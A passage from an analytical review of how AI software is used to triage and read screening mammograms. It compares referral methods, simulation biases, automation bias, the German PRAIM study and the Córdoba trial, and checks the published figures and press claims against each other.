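As in Germany, combining the software with radiologists gave better results on both measures than radiologists alone, even though the software by itself was worse on both. With the first CoDoC setting, the number of readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam, so AI alone decided about two thirds of exams. In their abstract, Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

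The second setting would have found about 14 more cancers and caused about 250 more false alarms, or about 18 false alarms for each additional cancer. That is a good trade judged by the earlier rate of 111 false recalls per missed cancer, provided the recalls lead to a diagnosis. Dvijotham and colleagues call the specificity at this setting noninferior, but their margin was 5 percentage points, so specificity could have fallen almost to 91.1%, more than doubling the false alarms, and still have counted as noninferior.

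They also tried passing exams to one radiologist instead of two, and they describe this as more accurate than double reading at 15% of a single reader's workload. At that workload, specificity was 96.5%, slightly higher than with double reading, but sensitivity was only 64.4%, which means about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much detecting each cancer is valued, and it is not an improvement at a rate of 111 to 1.

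#### Two American tests

In an archive from New York University, where one radiologist had read each exam and the AI came from a different developer, CoDoC would have lowered the recall rate from 159 to 88 per 1,000 exams and more than halved the radiologists' reading workload. CoDoC and the radiologists both had a sensitivity of 96.7%, but the test included only about 30 cancers, of which each missed one.

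The other American test used Google's own AI on a population it had not been trained for. The AI alone was less accurate than the radiologists, with a sensitivity of 48.3% and a specificity of 86.3%. After the researchers fitted the referral rule to local exams, the combined system matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 50.0% and raised specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%. A hospital could therefore adapt the rule without retraining the AI, but it would first need to collect its own exams with known outcomes.

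Referral does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested it on chest X-rays with five commercial tuberculosis products, and it brought no significant improvement for the two most accurate. Even when they fitted the rule to the test exams, which should have made it look better than it was, it improved results very little. If the AI does at least as well as the radiologists at every score, referring exams to them adds work without improving accuracy.

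All these results come from past exams, in what Google DeepMind (2023) calls a "hypothetical medical setting".

### Putting a price on each decision

Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025) compared designs by their total cost in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making in screening mammography*. According to a press release from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, their model includes three strategies: radiologists read every exam, AI reads every exam, or AI clears the low-risk exams and delegates the ambiguous and high-risk ones to radiologists. The third strategy, which they call delegation, is rule-out alone.

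The model adds up the costs of introducing the AI, the radiologists' time, follow-up tests and possible lawsuits. The researchers based the accuracy of AI and radiologists on data from a 2016–2017 international contest for mammography software. Delegation was the cheapest strategy, saving up to 30.1%, but this maximum is not a forecast for a typical clinic. The contest software was also several generations older than today's products.

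Knowing when delegation is the best strategy may be more useful than knowing the percentage. Ahsen said that it works best when cancer is rare or moderately common, and that populations with more cancer may need to rely more on radiologists. The earlier cost inequality supports this. Ahsen also thought that AI could take on more of the work in countries with few radiologists, where each reading is in effect more expensive.

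Lawsuits can affect whether a clinic automates, even if the software's accuracy stays the same. If courts hold AI to a stricter standard than doctors, a cancer missed in an exam that the AI cleared alone costs the clinic more than one that a radiologist missed. Ahsen warned that health care organisations might then avoid automation even where it would save money overall.

This kind of model can justify closing exams even if the programme finds fewer cancers, as long as the savings are large enough. A lower total cost therefore does not prove the press release's claim that delegation does not compromise patient safety.

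### Which exams each method refers

The four methods give different reasons for sending an exam to a radiologist.

| Method | An exam goes to radiologists if | Can AI call an exam positive? | Share of exams AI decides | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | Its score is between two thresholds | Yes, through the safety net | About 65% | One radiologist |
| Verboom's team | The entropy of its most suspicious region is high | Yes, by direct recall | 38% | Double reading |
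| Dvijotham and colleagues | Clinicians have done better than AI at that score | Yes, by direct recall | About two thirds in Britain | Double reading in Britain, one radiologist in the US |
| Ahsen and colleagues | AI rates it ambiguous or high-risk | No | Depends on costs | Radiologists reading every exam |

The studies differ in their software, the women screened and the comparison used, so the shares in the table should not be read as a ranking. Verboom's team had the hardest task in one respect, because its weaker model had to perform as well as two radiologists.

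The methods would differ most on exams that both the software and the radiologists often get wrong. Leibig and colleagues' thresholds and the Dutch entropy limit would still send these exams to radiologists, whereas CoDoC would leave them to the AI if the radiologists' record at those scores was worse than the AI's. The drawback is that CoDoC's rule is tied to particular radiologists. However, when Dvijotham and colleagues tested it in Britain on readers whose decisions it had not learned from, it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader.

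CoDoC also referred more exams from women over 70 to radiologists. The AI raised too many false alarms for this group. CoDoC had no information about age and did this only because these women's scores more often fell in the range where radiologists had done better than the AI.

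## What simulations on past mammograms cannot show

Researchers who run AI on old mammograms know how each woman fared, but only after the care she received. If the AI clears a woman whom radiologists recalled, the archive still shows whether she had cancer, because doctors tested her. If it recalls a woman whom radiologists cleared, there are no follow-up tests to check. Researchers can therefore count the cancers that rule-out would miss more reliably than the extra cancers that rule-in or a safety net would find.

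### Women whom only the AI flagged

Simulations classify these women by whether they were diagnosed before their next screen. If the AI flags a tumour that is diagnosed later than that, it counts as a false alarm, as in Copenhagen, and the AI looks less specific than it is. Longer follow-up, such as the 39 months in the British test of CoDoC, picks up more of these tumours, but it also credits the AI with detecting some that had not yet begun at the time of the screen.

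Several screening units have since checked such flags in live screening. Two radiologists read every exam as usual, the AI scored it separately, and radiologists then looked again at exams that only the AI had flagged. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on Aberdeen, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on a German unit. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives figures from Stockholm. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a fourth evaluation, in which the software performed poorly.

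| Evaluation | Exams flagged only by AI | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 | 10 |
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 | 19 |
| Fourth evaluation | 1,135 | 1 | 0 |

Overall, about one flag in 130 led to a cancer diagnosis. But radiologists dismissed 94% of the flags, and nobody tested those women, so even live studies verify only the flags that radiologists find convincing. In Aberdeen, the three-year follow-up that might reveal further cancers is not yet complete.

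Radiologists in the Stockholm study may have dismissed too many of the cases that only the AI flagged. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the radiologist group. The team suspects that radiologists rely more on a colleague's opinion than on the software's output, although the signs that the AI picked up may also have been subtler.

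Many dismissals had a good reason. In just over half of those in Aberdeen, the reviewers could see that the breast had not notably changed since an earlier mammogram. Automatic recall would have sent those women for tests. But the software in these four evaluations flagged between 3% and 12% of all exams on its own, while the Danish simulations reserved automatic recall for the very highest scores, where cancer should be more common.

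### Interval cancers credited to the AI

A high score on the mammogram of a woman who later had an interval cancer does not prove that the AI detected the cancer. Lehnen and colleagues found one woman whose exam got the top score because of a spot in her right breast, when her cancer was in the left. They counted the exam as a miss, but a simulation that used only exam scores would have counted it as a success.

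Larsen and colleagues cite a Swedish review of 429 interval cancers, of which 143 had the top AI score at the previous screen. In 83 of the 143, the AI had marked the right place and radiologists could see at least a minimal sign of cancer there. Crediting the AI with all 143 would therefore have greatly overstated its contribution. Even when a woman is recalled at the right time, further tests can miss the cancer. In the Swiss study of interval cancers described earlier, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, 13.5% of the women had already had further investigation in the programme that did not find the cancer.

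This bias makes any design that adds recalls look better than it is. Larsen and colleagues therefore calculate sensitivity with and without the credit, and expect the true value to lie in between. When AI closes exams with scores of 1 to 5, sensitivity is 76.8% without the credit and 81.5% with it. Double reading has a sensitivity of 78.6%, so which design looks better depends on whether the credit is given. For the AI design to match double reading, radiologists would have to find 17 of the 45 interval cancers that had reached consensus.

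### Reading a list with more cancers in it

Simulations of rule-out reuse the decisions radiologists made when they read a full list of exams. If AI removed most of the normal exams, a larger share of those left would contain cancer, and people search differently when they expect to find something. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

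Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of an American hospital, where 14 radiologists read them without knowing which ones had been added. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed the first time.

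The radiologists in the second sitting knew they were in an experiment, so the setting changed along with the share of cancers. False alarms also rose, from 20% to 27%, although chance could explain the rise. Evans and colleagues think that radiologists are more willing to call a doubtful exam suspicious when cancer is common. In an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, the area under the ROC curve did not change with the share of cancers. This suggests that when cancer is more common, readers miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, without getting better at telling exams with cancer from those without it.

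When cancer is more common among the exams they read, radiologists can catch more cancers but also flag many more healthy women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 Swedish screening exams, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Other radiologists who read the set of 758 caught 81% but cleared only 67%. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers tried to use this effect by adding fake targets to a simulated screening task. In one experiment, participants found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled.

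A simulation of rule-out therefore probably understates both how many cancers radiologists would find in the remaining exams and how many women they would recall. The effect should be small at moderate closure rates. Closing 60% of exams raises the share of remaining exams with cancer only to about 1.5%. Evans and colleagues' test cases had raised the share from about 0.3% to 1%, a change they considered too small to matter. When the Norwegian simulation closed nine tenths of the exams, about 5% of the rest showed cancer, so radiologists' behavior could change more.

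The American simulation closed 36% of exams and assumed that radiologists would then find 30% more cancers in the rest. In the hospital experiment, detection rose by only about a quarter, from 70% to 88%, when the share of cancers went from 1% to 50%. Closing 36% of exams raises that share by little more than half, so most of the assumed improvement would have to come from something else, such as AI support.

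Asking radiologists to reread old exams doesn't solve the problem, because researchers usually add cancer cases to keep the number of exams manageable. Constance Lehman of Harvard Medical School says in RSNA's *Responsible Steps to Implementing AI in Breast Screening* that results from such studies are unlikely to apply directly to community practice.

### Modelling how readers react to the AI

In the proposed designs, radiologists would often see the AI's opinion as well as a different list of exams. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, tried to model how radiologists would react. They used their own AI system, BRAIx, and 149,105 exams from the screening programme in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each exam and a third settles disagreements.

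They compared five pathways with current practice. In the first three, AI made every decision, advised a single radiologist, or replaced one of the first two readers. In the fourth, triage, one radiologist read the 90% of exams with the lowest scores and the usual team read the rest. The fifth, band-pass, combined rule-out with rule-in. The table omits the single-reader pathway and gives results before accounting for any reaction to the AI.

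| Pathway | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 79.8% | 96.0% | 308,091 |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | 0 |
| AI replaces one reader | 82.3% | 96.3% | 160,132 |
| Triage | 77.2% | 95.7% | 166,292 |
| Band-pass | 81.7% | 96.6% | 59,453 |

In the band-pass pathway, AI alone decided about 81% of exams. The pathway flagged 25 more women with cancer than current practice did and produced 779 fewer false alarms. These counts treat every recall of a woman with cancer as a detected cancer. They therefore give current practice 1,061 detected cancers, although the programme diagnosed only 1,042 at screening. The other 19 must be interval cancers in women whom radiologists had recalled and then cleared.

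Frazer and colleagues then simulated radiologists switching to the AI's decision in up to half of the cases where the two disagreed. Radiologists switched only when the AI was right in the favourable version, and only when it was wrong in the unfavourable one. A neutral version imitated automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, by having them switch equally often whether the AI was right or wrong.

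Sensitivity varied most for triage. With half the disagreements changed, it was about 83% in the favourable version and 73% in the unfavourable one, a difference twice as large as the gap between triage and the best pathway in the table. Triage matched current practice if radiologists accepted 15% of the AI's valid corrections and none of its mistakes. Sensitivity varied much less when the AI replaced one reader, because only the third reader saw the AI's opinion. It stayed above that of current practice until radiologists adopted roughly 30% of the AI's mistakes.

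For band-pass, the favourable version improved both sensitivity and specificity. In the unfavourable version, sensitivity fell considerably, mainly because the third reader dismissed cancers that the AI had also missed, while specificity stayed near 96%. Radiologists' reactions to the AI could affect only the middle group of exams, since no radiologist read the others. Letting the software decide more exams without a radiologist therefore reduces the risk of automation bias but leaves more exams subject to the software's errors.

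The favourable and unfavourable versions are extremes, and real readers do some of each. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed their radiologists the AI's opinion, the readers found 16 cancers they had previously missed and missed 39 they had previously found. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI had been set for ordinary screening, and its opinions moved the readers' decisions towards that setting. Frazer and colleagues also assumed that radiologists decide first and then reconsider, but according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Taib and colleagues found that false AI suggestions can change how radiologists search the image.

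The Australian model leaves out the change in the share of cancers, so it addresses only part of the problem with reusing past decisions. No simulation has yet combined the two effects.

### Thresholds and software that don't stay put

In the Malmö and Stockholm simulations, the threshold was chosen on the same exams used to test it, which makes the software look better than it would on new exams. Frazer and colleagues avoided this by using 49,796 exams from other women to set separate thresholds for each manufacturer's machines. But those exams came from the same programme and the same years as the test exams. Using them guards against a threshold that only fits the test exams by chance, but provides little evidence of how the threshold would work elsewhere or later.

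A threshold can drift quickly, as one did in Aberdeen. De Vries and colleagues took theirs from an earlier study at the same site, where the AI had flagged 13.0% of exams. In live use it flagged 14.6%. The machines had received new software in the meantime, which may explain the rise. The vendor had recommended recalibration, but the team had neither the time nor the approvals for it. In the fourth evaluation in the table of AI-only flags, the AI flagged 13.6% of women for recall and the radiologists recalled 3.2%, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

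If the AI's scores drift downwards, rule-out closes more exams, including more with cancer, and no radiologist reads those exams to notice the error. Upward drift reduces the programme's savings because the AI closes fewer exams.

Results can also change with the mix of women screened. In Victoria, AI alone did better than double reading among women attending for the first time, but not among those who had attended before, probably because radiologists could compare returning women's new images with older ones. Only 13% of the exams were first screens, so a programme with many new attenders could get quite different results from the same software.

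Archives also tend to leave out exams that the software can't process. In Aberdeen, the AI rejected 1,260 exams, about 10% of those it received, because they fell outside its approved use. If a simulation closes 60% of eligible exams but a tenth of all exams are ineligible, the programme can close only 54% of all exams. Another 4,992 women's images never reached the AI because an old coding error ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity.

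### What a paired trial can settle

*Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening* (Milch and Lee, 2025) lists better cancer detection and fewer recalls among the aims of using AI to read mammograms. Both depend on what radiologists do with the AI's output, which archives of past mammograms don't record. In an earlier editorial, Lee and Joann Elmore urged caution and pointed to troubling parallels with computer-aided detection, older software that radiologists had welcomed. According to UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit*, they worry that radiologists feel pressure to promote technology still unproven in population-level studies.

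A prospective paired trial puts each exam through both standard double reading and the AI design, as in the Córdoba trial that AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes. If doctors recall women flagged by either method, tests show which of the extra flags are cancers, so nobody has to guess whether a recall would have found them. The trial also measures how radiologists actually read when they have a shorter list and can see the AI's marks. The team can set the threshold before enrolling anyone. The results still apply only to one version of the software on particular machines.

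Radiologists in the standard arm also read the exams that AI closes. This protects the women and lets researchers directly count the cancers that radiologists found in those exams. But the women with these cancers are treated straight away, so the trial can't show how long the cancers would have gone undetected or how much they would have grown. It also can't compare interval cancer rates between the two designs, because every woman is screened under both. And it doesn't show how radiologists behave when they know that nobody else will look at the closed exams.

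Only a programme or trial that leaves exams unread by radiologists can answer those questions, and even then small harms would be very hard to detect. In the older Norwegian simulation, clearing half the exams without a radiologist would have missed 17 cancers among 122,969 exams. If all 17 had later appeared as interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would have risen from 1.67 to 1.81 per 1,000. A randomised trial would need about 1.4 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. With 50,000 in each group, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be to about 2.5 per 1,000.

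## The German deployment study and its hypothetical no-reader scenario

In PRAIM, a study by Eisemann and colleagues, German radiologists used AI in live screening but still read every exam. The study bears on rule-out because the software tagged 56.7% of the exams as normal, and the researchers later calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026) stresses the difference between the live study and this calculation, because Vara cites the study in support of its certificate for closing exams. Vara also helped run the study, as the University of Lübeck's project page, *PRAIM*, shows.

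### What AI support added

The 12 sites screened 463,094 women between July 2021 and February 2023. The researchers excluded 1,276 whose screening was cancelled or whose outcome was missing, leaving 461,818 in the analysis. For each exam, the 119 radiologists could choose between the AI viewer and their usual software. An exam counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through the AI viewer. That group had 260,739 women, and the control group had 201,079. In 59% of the AI group's exams, only one reader used the AI viewer, and the other did not see the AI's results.

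The team had set the thresholds on older German exams, aiming to tag 60% as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In live use, the software tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%. These rates were fairly close to the targets, even though the sites had machines from five manufacturers and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that chance could explain. Some of the early cancers might never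 have harmed the women, so part of the higher detection rate may be overdiagnosis.

Most of the gain could have come from the safety net. Radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 exams that they had called normal, and changed their minds on 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses (0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group). Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably an overstatement, because one radiologist's reading triggered each alert, and the second radiologist might have flagged some of the same exams anyway.

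Radiologists dismissed the other 52% of the alerts. In the earlier German simulation, dismissing between half and two thirds of the correct alerts would have cancelled the gain from decision referral. PRAIM does not yet show how many of the dismissed alerts were correct, and radiologists may have been right to reject most of them.

### Radiologists who chose their software by the tag

The worklist showed the normal tag before a radiologist decided which software to use. The AI viewer also had a tab that listed only the tagged exams, for faster reading. Some radiologists read those exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together, and because marks made in one program did not display properly in another at the consensus conference.

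As a result, 59.4% of the exams in the AI group were tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore had a larger share of the exams most likely to show cancer, which made AI support look less useful than it was. Without adjusting for this imbalance, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the control group had 6.0, a difference of 8%. If both groups had had the same share of exams tagged normal, the difference would have been about 23%.

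That simple correction doesn't account for who read the exams. Radiologists differ in skill and in how readily they recall women, and some used the AI viewer much more than others. So Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for both the tag and the set of radiologists who read each exam. From these they estimated each exam's propensity score, e, its chance of being in the AI group. They then used overlap weighting, which counts each AI-group exam as 1 − e and each control exam as e.

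Suppose two radiologists read 100 tagged exams together, and 90 of these are in the AI group. Each of the 90 counts as 0.1 and each of the other 10 counts as 0.9, so both groups get a total weight of 9. If the pair had split the exams evenly, each group's total weight would have been 25. A pair that always used AI would contribute nothing, because it has no exams in the other group for comparison. The results therefore mainly describe radiologists who often worked both with and without AI.

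The weighting matters even more for recalls than for cancers. Before weighting, the recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000) than in the control group (38.4 per 1,000). After weighting, it was 2.5% lower, so the finding that AI support did not increase recalls depends entirely on the weighting.

The team had planned a simpler analysis but changed it after radiologists described their habits in feedback sessions. Of the methods the team tried on simulated data, only overlap weighting both removed the bias and kept enough statistical power. As a placebo check, the researchers applied the same method to a sham intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated difference in detection was 0.8%, with an interval of −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but the interval is also consistent with a remaining bias of several percentage points. Also adjusting for age, breast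 density and screening round did not change the main estimate.

Some differences between the groups may remain because the adjustment accounted only for whether an exam was tagged normal, not for its exact score. Among untagged exams, the AI rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have had slightly more cancer to find. Adjusting for the radiologists could have removed some of that difference. The AI also had some influence on the control group, because a radiologist who switched software after checking the worklist already knew that the AI had not tagged the exam as normal.

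### Closing the tagged exams on paper

For the no-reader scenario, Eisemann and colleagues changed the outcome of every tagged exam in the AI group to normal. They kept the radiologists' actual decisions for the other exams and left the control group unchanged. The analysis was post hoc, added after the main study. The table gives the adjusted rates per 1,000 women.

| | Double reading without AI | AI support, all exams read | AI support, tagged exams closed |
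|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in cancers found | – | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Consensus conferences | 111.1 | 112.7 | 89.5 |
| Recalls | 38.3 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| Biopsies | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 |

*PRAIM*, an article on Vara's news site, says detection "still improved" in the scenario where no radiologist reviews the tagged exams. This is true compared with double reading without AI, but the improvement comes entirely from the exams that radiologists still read, with the safety net to alert them. Closing the tagged exams without a radiologist's review lowers the gain in detection from 17.6% to 16.7%.

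The fall in recalls would come mainly from closing the tagged exams without a radiologist. AI support alone lowered the recall rate by about 1 per 1,000, and closing those exams would have lowered it by nearly 5 more. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women with tagged exams and found cancer in 20, or one in 95. Those 20 were 1.2% of the group's 1,679 cancers.

The control group is more informative for a programme considering rule-out without the safety net, because radiologists there read without AI while the software still scored every exam. Eisemann and colleagues did not calculate this scenario, but their counts allow the calculation. Closing the 107,164 tagged exams without a radiologist reading them would have missed 25 of the 1,202 cancers that radiologists found (2.1%) and avoided 1,162 of the 7,727 recalls (15.0%). The detection rate would have fallen from 5.98 to 5.85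 per 1,000.

Using the weights from the earlier example, the reading saved and the 1,137 false recalls avoided would together be worth about 3,280 false recalls, and the harm from the 25 lost cancers would equal 2,775. Closing the exams comes out slightly ahead, but only because the weights give reading time a value. It would come out behind if the long-run figure were 30 lost cancers, which is well within what chance allows.

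Results from live use were less favourable than those from the large Norwegian archive. In the archive, a later version of Vara's software would have missed 0.4% of screen-detected cancers if it had cleared half the exams. In the German control group, it would have missed 2.1% while clearing 53%. The newer software may explain part of the difference. The threshold may also contribute, because the Norwegian team set it after ranking the exams, while the German team had to set it beforehand.

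### Whether the tag made radiologists less alert

Radiologists found cancer less often in tagged exams when at least one of them was using the AI viewer.

| Exams tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Consensus conferences per 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

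At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group's tagged exams, 16 more than they did. Possible explanations include automation bias in response to the normal tag and chance. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about one time in 15.

Radiologists in the AI group sent 30% more of the untagged exams to conference than the control group did, but only 2% more of the tagged ones. The safety net explains a small part of that difference. The rest is consistent with radiologists holding back when they saw the tag, so the slight increase for tagged exams does not rule out a loss of alertness. Holding back may also have spared some women a false alarm.

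These counts aren't adjusted for who read the exams, and radiologists chose which exams to submit through the AI viewer. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged exam could have switched to the usual software for its better zoom. If the second reader didn't use AI either, any cancer would have counted towards the control group. The two groups also had different mixes of sites and radiologists. PRAIM therefore gives reason to suspect that the tag made readers less alert, but can't prove it.

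*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct experimental evidence that software can have this effect. Ten British screening readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with marks from Lunit's software, while a camera tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze slightly less often on those images.

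The relative fall in that experiment, about 45%, is almost the same as the fall in cancers found per tagged exam in PRAIM. This is probably a coincidence. The effect should have been weaker in Germany, where most exams in the AI group had a second reader who did not see the tag. The experiment's cases were also very unusual, since nearly a quarter were cancers that the AI had missed, whereas in PRAIM radiologists found one cancer in about 5,800 tagged exams.

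If the tag did make radiologists less alert, careful reading of the tagged exams would have found more than the 20 cancers reported. The gain with all exams read could then have been somewhat higher than 17.6%, while the scenario's 16.7% would stay the same because it counts none of the cancers in tagged exams. Closing those exams without a reader would therefore lose more detections than the published comparison suggests.

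Interval cancers could help settle the question. If inattentive readers missed cancers, the interval cancer rate among tagged exams should be higher in the AI group than in the control group. Follow-up would also show how many of the dismissed alerts were correct, and whether finding more early cancers leads to fewer interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years. The University of Lübeck lists the project as finished in April 2025, but its page gives only the original results, and the team had published no interval cancer figures by early December 2026.

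### Fewer readings and less time saved

Closing 56.7% of exams would reduce the number of readings by 56.7%, which Eisemann and colleagues equate with the reduction in workload. It would reduce reading time by less, because the exams that AI closes are quicker to read than the others. In the AI group, a reading took 39 seconds on average for tagged exams and 67 seconds for the rest. A few very long readings raised these averages. The median was 16 seconds for tagged exams, 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for exams that triggered the safety net.

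Tagged exams made up 59.4% of the AI group, so their share of the reading time was:

**(0.594 × 39) / (0.594 × 39 + 0.406 × 67) = 46%**

Closing these exams would therefore remove 59% of the readings but only 46% of the reading time. That time saving is relative to reading the exams with AI support. The saving relative to ordinary double reading could be larger, because the tag itself may speed up reading, but the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports that consultants in Singapore took an average of 73 seconds to read a mammogram without cancer when they worked alone, and 58 seconds with AI.

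Radiologists also spend time on consensus discussions and recalls. Hovda and colleagues allowed 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for each exam discussed and an hour for each recall. At those rates, and assuming both readers took the average times, closing the tagged exams in PRAIM's AI group would have saved about 3,400 hours of reading, 1,700 hours of discussion and 1,900 hours of recall work, or about 27% of the time radiologists spent on the three tasks. Half of the saving comes from discussing and recalling fewer women, so it would shrink if radiologists flagged more of the exams they still read.

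The German reading times also lower the earlier estimate that closing 49% of exams in Norway would save 3.2 person-years of reading. If closed exams are quicker to read than the others by the same proportion as tagged exams in PRAIM, closing 49% would save about 2.3 person-years, and closing 59% would save about 3.0.

Hovda and colleagues found a similar limit when they modelled AI replacing one of the two readers on every exam, rather than closing exams. This would save 3.3 person-years, or 4.5% of radiologists' work at the breast centres. Even the largest centres, with seven to ten radiologist positions, would each save only about a third of a position. They weighed these savings against the cost of licences and computer systems, and the time radiologists, physicists and technical staff would spend testing the software locally and checking its quality afterwards.

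## The Córdoba trial of AI clearance

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, set its rule for clearing exams in advance and applied it as women came for screening. The German researchers had waited until radiologists had read the exams, then calculated which ones AI could have cleared. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* reports the trial's results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The trial tested a strategy in which radiologists did not read 63.6% of exams. The strategy found 30 more cancers than standard double reading, but it also recalled more women than the trial's limit allowed.

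### An earlier simulation at the same hospital

The Córdoba radiologists had already tested the idea on old images. In *AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening*, Raya-Povedano, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2021) used 15,987 exams from a local study in which each woman had both a two-dimensional mammogram and tomosynthesis. There were 98 screen-detected and 15 interval cancers. The simulation had AI clear the least suspicious exams and kept the radiologists' original decisions for the rest, except that AI also recalled women with very suspicious exams whom the radiologists had cleared.

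| | Reading time | Cancers found, out of 113 | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, two-dimensional | 222 hours | 76 | 807 |
| Double reading, tomosynthesis | 568 hours | 92 | 706 |
| AI strategy, tomosynthesis | 156 hours | 95 | 588 |

Tomosynthesis found more cancers than two-dimensional mammography, but each reading took 64 seconds instead of 25. If AI cleared most of the exams, the hospital could switch to tomosynthesis and still spend less time reading than it had on two-dimensional mammograms.

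Some of the detections credited to AI came from automatic recall. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography, DBT workload for radiologists* describes a 66-year-old woman whom none of the original readers had recalled. The software marked the same mass on her mammography and tomosynthesis images, but only the tomosynthesis score was high enough to trigger a recall. Four months later she found a lump that turned out to be unrelated, but doctors diagnosed a 6 mm invasive cancer where the software had marked the mass.

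Raya-Povedano and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how radiologists would perform if they read only the most suspicious 30% of exams, and a trial was needed to find out.

### Two strategies for every exam

Trials.co's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba* reproduces the trial's registry entry, first posted in June 2021. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists independently read every exam without AI. Under the AI strategy, no radiologist read exams with a Transpara score below 8, and two radiologists read the others with the software's help. The AI could clear exams but not recall anyone. The trial excluded women with breast implants or symptoms.

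*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) explains that the unit still had no consensus conference, so a recall required only one radiologist to agree with a mark from the software.

The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. The maker calibrated it so that scores of 1 to 7 should cover about 70% of exams, but in Córdoba they covered 62.1% of two-dimensional exams and 65.5% of tomosynthesis exams. In another evaluation of the software, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 58.2% and 68.1% fell in the low-risk group.

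### More cancers, and too many recalls

The figures in the table come from the trial's abstract and published summaries. The numbers of women recalled are derived from the share of those women who turned out to have cancer, which was 13.2% under both strategies.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
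| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,501 (4.8%) | 1,723 (5.5%) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1,303 (4.2%) | 1,495 (4.8%) |

The trial team had set a noninferiority margin of 5%, relative to the standard strategy, for both detection and recall. Detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), so the AI strategy was superior as well as noninferior for detection.

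Recall failed the noninferiority test. The 5% margin allowed for about 75 extra recalls, and there were 222. According to the abstract of *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, the increase was 14.8%, with an interval of 9.0% to 20.6%, well above the margin even at its lower end. AuntMinnie reported that recall had achieved noninferiority, and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, added that the increase was not statistically significant. The interval contradicts both statements.

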